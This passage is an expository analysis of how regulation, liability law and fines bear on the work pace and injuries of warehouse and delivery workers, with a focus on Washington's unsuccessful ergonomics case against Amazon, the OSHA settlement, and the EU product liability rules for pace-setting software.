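Under the "reasonably practicable" standard in Australian safety law, an employer may refuse a precaution because of its cost only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. For the ordinary packing job in the earlier estimates, preventing one injury by slowing down costs about $770,000 in lost output. That is 16 times the basic cost of an injury, $48,000, and a court might well accept it as grossly disproportionate. But it is only four times the $192,000 estimate that includes pain and unrecorded cases, so the outcome could depend on how the court counts the harm.

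### Delivery promises

Rules on targets do not change the customer's deadline, which can recreate the pressure on workers. China and India have tried to change the deadline.

In 2021 Chinese regulators issued guidance telling food delivery platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" to assess couriers. It told them to set moderate standards for order numbers and punctuality, and to allow more time for deliveries. Suppose five couriers took 22, 25, 30, 34 and 40 minutes over the same route. A platform that sets the deadline by the fastest trip allows 22 minutes, and one that uses the median allows 30. But the median comes from couriers who are already hurrying. If a 30-minute deadline leads the slower two to run red lights and finish in 28, the next median is 28. A standard based on colleagues' speed can tighten without anyone deciding that it should, much like Amazon's ranking. A fixed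 minimum time per kilometer would not have this problem.

In January 2026, after strikes by delivery workers, India's labor minister pressed fast-delivery companies to stop advertising ten-minute grocery delivery, and Blinkit, one of the largest, dropped the slogan. No statute required the change, and although it may reduce customers' impatience, it doesn't lengthen any rider's deadline or stop an app from favoring the fastest riders. A rider can cover the distance in ten minutes without speeding if the warehouse is close enough, so a better test of the pressure to speed is how much time the app allows for the ride and what happens to riders who exceed it.

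### When a limit beats a price

A price on injuries lets a company decide how fast to go, while a limit takes part of that decision away. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out when each is better in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). The regulator has to fix a charge or a cap in advance, without knowing exactly how valuable output will be. If the value and the harm of each further item change in straight lines as the pace rises, then

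average advantage of the charge = variance of the value × (b − h) ÷ (2 × b²)

Here b is how quickly the value of the next item falls as the pace rises, and h is how quickly the harm of the next item grows. The charge is better when b is larger than h, and the cap is better when h is larger.

The packing example from the section on software objectives shows why. A charge of 4 cents an item and a cap of 260 items an hour lead to the same pace in a normal month. In peak season, when each item is worth 3 cents more, the charge lets the pace rise to 290. The table shows the effect per packer per hour of those 30 extra items.

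| Harm of each further item | Value of extra output | Extra injury cost | Charge compared with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4 cents | $1.65 | $1.20 | 45 cents better |
| Rises by 0.3 cents for each item an hour above 260 | $1.65 | $2.55 | 90 cents worse |

Light packing may resemble the first row, although the evidence on fast, light work is unsettled. Heavy lifting probably resembles the second row, because harm rises sharply once the work does more damage than the body can repair. Heavy jobs are therefore the best candidates for a cap.

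A charge per injury, unlike a charge per item, would rise automatically with the harm. That advantage is mostly theoretical where injuries appear late or are never recorded. A cap on handling rate or on an exposure index works from the first shift, and an inspector can check it without having to find injured workers.

There is also a moral argument for limits, which is that a company shouldn't wear out a packer's shoulder to save a few cents a parcel, even if it pays for the injury. Someone who accepts this will want a limit even though a full injury charge would hardly slow ordinary packing, a result from which an economist could conclude that the pace is about right. The moral argument doesn't depend on the price calculation, but the calculation is still useful for estimating what a limit would cost.

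Caps have their own drawbacks. A legal cap would need to follow an exposure index to suit both workers handling paperbacks and those handling dog food, and that index would have to be measured and could be disputed. If the company keeps its delivery promise without hiring more people, workers may make up the difference by skipping breaks or working unpaid before their shifts.

For most warehouses, combining a cap on exposure in the heaviest jobs with a charge for injuries in every job seems better than either alone. The cap would protect workers where the harm rises fastest, and the charge would give the company a reason to buy better shelves for jobs already below the cap. Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed a similar combination for noise. A cap would need a rule for days when, for example, four of twenty packers call in sick, and the simplest rule is to let some parcels ship late.

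## Safety citations and lawsuits

Unlike a legal cap on pace, liability applies after someone is hurt, when a company has to pay because it caused the injury or failed to prevent it. In principle, liability could work like an injury tax, with courts adding up each victim's losses so that no government has to set a rate. But American law keeps most injured workers from suing their employers and leaves pace largely to safety inspectors, whose fines are small and whose most thorough case against a warehouse has so far failed.

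### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than a reasonable company would have, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell distinguished the care people take from their level of activity. For a motorist, care means driving attentively, and the level of activity is the number of miles she drives. Even an attentive motorist sometimes hits someone, and the risk grows with the miles. Because she pays for those accidents under strict liability but not under negligence, only strict liability gives her a reason to drive less.

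In a warehouse, care includes training, step stools and sensible shelf heights, while the level of activity is the number of items handled. Suppose a company has already taken every precaution a court would demand, and each item still carries 4 cents of injury cost. In the earlier packing example, the next item is worth 0.1 × (300 − q) cents at q items an hour. The company then chooses

negligence: 0.1 × (300 − q) = 0, so q = 300

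strict liability: 0.1 × (300 − q) = 4, so q = 260

So a negligence rule could work perfectly for equipment and still leave the pace where software that ignores injuries would set it.

A court could treat speed as a matter of care instead, as it does for motorists. But it can judge a motorist against a speed limit, and there is none for picking. To find a reasonable pace, it would have to weigh the lost output against the injuries that slower work would prevent, which Amazon's own analysts could not agree on. A court could much more easily establish whether a trailer had a step stool. Shavell thought courts leave activity levels out of negligence because of this kind of difficulty.

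### The bar on suits by employees

Workers' compensation is already a form of strict liability, because an injured packer doesn't have to prove that her employer did anything wrong. The employer therefore has some reason to consider the pace of work as well as equipment. But the compensation is too low, because benefits leave out much of the loss and the worker generally can't sue for the rest.

In Washington, the bar on lawsuits can also block claims by an injured worker's family members, and it generally protects a colleague who causes an injury while doing their job, as Parker explains in *Washington State's Exclusive Remedy Rule* (2026). A picker therefore can't usually sue the manager who enforced a target, or presumably the engineer who wrote the software, if they all work for the same company. In May 2026, a chemical tank burst at a Washington paper mill and killed 11 employees. The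 operator has told a judge that workers' compensation law blocks a wrongful death suit, according to Law360's *Mill Co. Says It's Immune To Suit Over Deadly Tank Collapse*.

Washington makes an exception when an employer deliberately intended to injure a worker, who can then collect benefits and also sue for her remaining losses. She generally has to prove that the employer actually knew an injury was certain and willfully disregarded that knowledge. The employer's knowledge of a serious risk is not enough. In *Cockrum v. C.H. Murphy/Clark-Ullman* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that knowledge of a "virtual certainty" can be enough for diseases that appear long after exposure.

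Even the relaxed test fits injuries caused by pace poorly. A company that runs a warehouse with 1,000 workers and 6.5 injuries per 100 workers a year can be virtually certain that someone will get hurt this year. But an average packer's chance of injury is about 6.5 percent, and a target 10 percent higher would raise it to about 7.2 percent if injuries rise in proportion to pace. A court would have to accept certainty about the group as certainty about an injury, and treat a worn tendon like a latent disease. The worker would also need to show that the company knew pace was the cause, and Amazon's internal studies, which the Senate HELP Committee made public in 2024, contain evidence on both sides of that question.

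Workers' compensation may not cover some harm. Parker notes that Washington generally doesn't cover mental conditions caused by repeated stress as occupational diseases. A worker worn down by months of warnings might therefore receive no benefits. She could argue that the bar on lawsuits doesn't apply to her either, since it covers only claims within the compensation system, but she would then need to prove negligence.

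### What a safety regulator must prove

Regulators can act against employers even where employees can't sue them. The general duty clause of the federal Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep their workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA uses the clause where it has no specific standard, as with repetitive strain. OSHA issued an ergonomics standard in November 2000, but Congress repealed it the following March under the Congressional Review Act, which also forbids the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorizes one.

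To win a general duty case, OSHA has to prove four things:

- A condition at the workplace was hazardous.
- The employer or its industry recognized the hazard.
- The hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm.
- A feasible change would have eliminated or materially reduced it.

The last requirement is especially hard to meet when OSHA asks for a slower pace. On the earlier estimates, working 10 percent more slowly might prevent 10 percent of injuries or only 2 percent. A judge might well call the larger reduction material. If OSHA asks for a lifting aid instead, it can point to the lifts the aid removes, without estimating how speed affects injuries.

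The maximum federal fines set in January 2025 were $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a willful or repeated one. An employer that contests a federal citation in good faith doesn't have to fix the hazard until the case ends.

Washington is one of more than twenty states that run their own safety agencies for private employers. Its voters repealed the state's ergonomics rules in 2003, but the state's Supreme Court later ruled 8–1 that regulators could still act against serious ergonomic hazards under the state's general duty clause, as The Daily Herald's *Court upholds safety rules* reported. That clause became the basis for the best test so far of whether a regulator can force a warehouse to slow down.

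### Washington's case against Amazon

The state's Department of Labor & Industries cited three Amazon sites between May 2021 and March 2022. Information about the fines comes from press coverage collected in the Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon on Trial*.

| Site | Date of citation | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | May 2021 | $7,000 |
| Sumner | December 2021 | $7,000 |
| DuPont | January 2022 | $7,000 |
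| Kent | March 2022 | $60,000 |

The first citation was largely about care. In its *Citation and Notice* (2021), the department accused Amazon of not following parts of its own ergonomics program at DuPont, such as analyzing jobs and addressing the riskiest ones first.

Pace was central at Kent. In *Declaration of Richard Goggins* (2023), the department's ergonomist wrote that workers there handled smaller and lighter goods than workers at DuPont but worked faster. He classed many of the jobs as risky because of the speed, frequent grasping and awkward positions. The department found serious hazards in 10 of the 12 processes it evaluated, according to its announcement, *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (2022). The department called the violation willful because it had already cited Amazon for similar hazards.

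The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries (2022) suggested fixes for Kent that included vacuum lifts, adjustable platforms and job rotation. It also suggested basing the pace of each process, and the periods of work and rest, on an ergonomic analysis. This would have left Amazon to work out the numbers, which is sensible when jobs differ so much, but it meant the department had no specific speed to defend.

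In *Department's Opposition to Motion to Stay Abatement* (2022), the department said it had collected more data than in any previous ergonomics inspection, including readings from motion sensors on workers' lower backs. It obtained a court order to collect the data after accusing Amazon of interfering. Workers at Kent had 119 musculoskeletal disorders in 2021 and lost 4,644 days to them. Claims Journal reports that about 40 percent of the employees surveyed had felt pain in the previous seven days. Without a comparison group, that figure can't establish what caused the pain.

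Washington requires employers to fix serious hazards while they appeal, unless the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals grants a stay. The requirement mattered because the department expected the case to take at least four years. Amazon asked for stays at DuPont and Kent. At Kent, it argued that the department was seeking a "fundamental redesign and retrofit" of most of the building before proving anything. The department replied that its interim demands involved no such redesign, and that Amazon had little reason to object to measures it claimed to be taking already.

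The board refused both stays. Legal Newsline's *Ruling on ergonomics penalty a pain for Amazon* reports that in the Kent case, Amazon had not told its workers about the appeal or their right to take part. Amazon then sued in federal court, arguing that having to fix the alleged hazards before the appeal ended violated its right to due process. It lost in March 2023, according to GlobeSt's *Federal Court Rules Amazon Can't Delay Warehouse Safety Upgrade* (2023).

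The hearing on the citations themselves opened that July. A year later, Judge Stephen Pfeifer dismissed all four. According to the Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024), he found that Amazon had a robust safety program and that the department had been "unpersuasive" in linking high injury rates to specific jobs.

The department asked the full board to review the ruling, arguing that it had proved Amazon could reduce injuries by changing its equipment, processes and expectations of workers. It added that injury levels in all its earlier prosecutions had been far lower. The board refused in October 2024 without giving reasons. The department then said it would appeal to superior court. That court does not appear to have published a decision by early December 2026, so the ruling stands.

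The judge's objection identifies a real gap in the department's evidence. A high injury rate for a whole building shows that something there hurts people, and a high exposure score shows that a particular job is strenuous, but the department also needed to show that people in the strenuous jobs got hurt more often. To isolate the effect of pace, it needed to show that they got hurt more often when they worked faster. An appeal may not help much, because the superior court would use the record from the 2023 hearing.

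Amazon said the ruling found that the state lacked evidence that the pace was hazardous, Claims Journal reported, which is different from proving that the work is safe. The Bend Bulletin describes the outcome more strongly, as a ruling that Amazon had not put its workers at increased risk. Either way, other regulators now know that exposure scores and a high injury rate may not be enough to win.

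During the hearing on the first four citations, the department made a more promising argument in a new citation at Sumner. It alleged that people loading delivery vans had too little time to lift properly or accept help. The pace made it "impractical" to follow Amazon's safety training, according to The Columbian's *Amazon forced drivers to work at dangerously fast pace, WA regulator says*. This argument treats speed as a failure of care, since training doesn't protect workers who have no time to apply it. An inspector could test the claim with a stopwatch, without estimating how injuries respond to pace. Amazon disputed the allegations and appealed.

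The department also proposed $85,800 in fines at Amazon's Spokane fulfillment center, where workers had filed more than 400 claims for musculoskeletal disorders in three years, according to its announcement, *Another Amazon fulfillment center cited for unsafe conditions*.

### The federal settlement

Five months after the Washington ruling, Amazon settled a federal case over ergonomic hazards at ten sites in seven states. Under the *Corporate-Wide Stipulation and Settlement Agreement* (2024), OSHA withdrew its ergonomic citations at nine of the sites. It narrowed the citation at the tenth, in Waukegan, Illinois, to a failure to apply Amazon's own policies when workers moved televisions.

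The fine for that one citation rose from $15,625 to $145,000, about nine times the maximum for a single serious violation. The original fines for all ten sites totaled $169,644, so Amazon paid 85 percent of that amount while nearly all of the findings were dropped. The payment made little difference to a company of its size. The lost findings matter more, because OSHA can no longer use them as evidence the next time it has to show that Amazon recognized a hazard.

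The agreement requires Amazon to keep trained ergonomics staff, assess each site's risks every year and use feasible controls. Most of the terms require it to "continue" what it was doing. None mentions the pace of work or targets. Amazon stresses that the agreement does not direct it to adopt new safety controls.

Workers gained something from the agreement, which covers most types of Amazon warehouse and delivery site under OSHA's jurisdiction and lets OSHA enter the ten cited sites without a warrant to check compliance. But it also makes new citations harder. When OSHA receives an ergonomic complaint, it must usually email Amazon first and give the company two weeks to reply. If the reply satisfies OSHA, it will not inspect the site or issue a citation. Where Amazon has already reduced a risk, OSHA must show that any further measure would materially reduce it again. If Amazon has improved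 shelf heights, for example, OSHA could find it harder to argue for a slower pace.

The agreement runs for two years from its signing in December 2024, so it expires later this month unless the parties have extended it for a third year.

### Bystanders and contractors' staff

The bar on lawsuits by injured workers doesn't stop other people from suing the company. In 1989, a Domino's driver in St. Louis ran a red light and hit Jean Kinder's car. In December 1993, a jury awarded her almost $79 million, nearly all of it in punitive damages. Within days, Domino's dropped its 30-minute delivery guarantee, citing a public perception that its drivers were reckless.

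This was easier than a warehouse case partly because a crash has a date, a driver and a police report, which a worn shoulder lacks. The guarantee was also famous, so a jury could easily see why a driver might hurry. An app that quietly gives more work to the fastest riders has no slogan to show a jury, though its records might serve instead. Punitive damages punish conduct rather than measure harm, so such verdicts are an erratic way to put a price on speed. Most crash victims receive far less than this amount.

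Contractors' employees may also be able to sue. If a driver for one of Amazon's delivery contractors hurts her back, she claims workers' compensation from the contractor, which is then generally immune from being sued. Amazon says it is not her employer, which weakens any claim that the bar protects it too. She could sue Amazon for negligence, but would need to show that it controlled her work closely enough to owe her a duty of care. The route and number of stops its software assigned would be important evidence. If she won, the contractor's insurer could usually recover the benefits it had paid, moving still more of the cost to the company that set the pace.

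State rules often block these lawsuits. Some states extend the bar on suing an employer to companies that contract out part of their regular business. Many also treat a warehouse as an employer of the agency workers it directs, even when the agency buys the insurance. The federal general duty clause is of limited use here because it protects only a company's own employees.

### Software vendors

A worker can also sue the maker of a machine that injures her, because the maker isn't her employer. For the same reason, she could potentially sue a company that sells pace-setting software. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, to which strict liability for defects can apply, or a service, for which a victim usually has to prove negligence. A vendor would also argue that its customer chose the target. That defense is good if the program displays a number a manager typed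 in, but weaker if it raises targets by itself until workers start to miss them.

If the vendor had to pay for injuries, it would have a reason to make its software account for them or to refuse to set targets above a safe level. But it might require customers to cover its legal costs, so the warehouse could still end up paying. This wouldn't affect a company like Amazon that writes its own software, because it is both the vendor and the employer.

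The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but does have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. Several provisions could help with injuries from pace:

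- Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if it refuses.
- They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.
- Claims for injuries that are slow to appear can remain possible for up to 25 years, compared with the usual ten.
- Medically recognized psychological harm counts as damage.

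The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, so the directive could cover software written in-house. However, some countries, such as Germany, bar most employees from suing their employers over work accidents, and courts would have to decide how those rules fit with the directive.

Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is harder to show for pace-setting software, because a program that sets a target of 350 items an hour may be working exactly as designed. A worker might argue that software for lifting jobs should account for weight and fatigue, or at least warn a manager when a target exceeds a recognized limit, such as one calculated with the NIOSH lifting equation. No court has had the chance to rule on this question under the directive.

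### Fines compared with the value of speed

The Kent warehouse usually employs 2,600 people, according to The Chronicle's *Hazardous by Design*. At $50,000 a year per worker, a 1 percent faster pace saves about $1.3 million a year in labor. The table shows how long that saving would take to cover various penalties.

| Penalty | Amount | Time to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Each of Washington's first three fines | $7,000 | 2 days |
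| Washington's fine for Kent | $60,000 | 17 days |
| Federal settlement | $145,000 | 41 days |
| Federal maximum for one willful violation | $165,514 | 46 days |
| Domino's verdict of 1993, not adjusted for inflation | $79 million | 61 years |

The $60,000 fine was about 1 percent of the cost of Kent's 119 musculoskeletal disorders in 2021, at $48,000 each. Even that figure overstates the deterrent, because a company pays only if a regulator inspects the site, issues a citation and wins.

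If every injured worker could instead sue and recover in full, those 119 MSDs would cost the company about $5.7 million a year. If injuries rise in proportion to pace, working 1 percent faster would add about $57,000 to that cost while still saving $1.3 million in labor. At $192,000 per injury, it would add about $228,000. Lifting the bar on lawsuits would compensate workers far better and give the company more reason to buy equipment, but, like a full injury charge, it would probably do little to slow ordinary packing.

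An order to fix the hazard could cost far more than the fine. If the department had won and workers at Kent had needed to slow down by 10 percent, shipping the same goods would have taken about 290 more workers, costing $14 million a year. That is 240 times the fine, which helps explain why Amazon would fight a $60,000 penalty for years. Eric Frumin, the Strategic Organizing Center's health and safety director, said before the hearing that the case was about changing the jobs, not money.

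Orders also have to be enforced. Under federal law, an employer that fails to fix a hazard after a final order faces fines of up to $16,550 a day. A full year of maximum fines would total about $6 million, less than half the cost of slowing Kent by a tenth. OSHA can also ask a federal appeals court to enforce the order, and a company that still disobeyed would risk being held in contempt.
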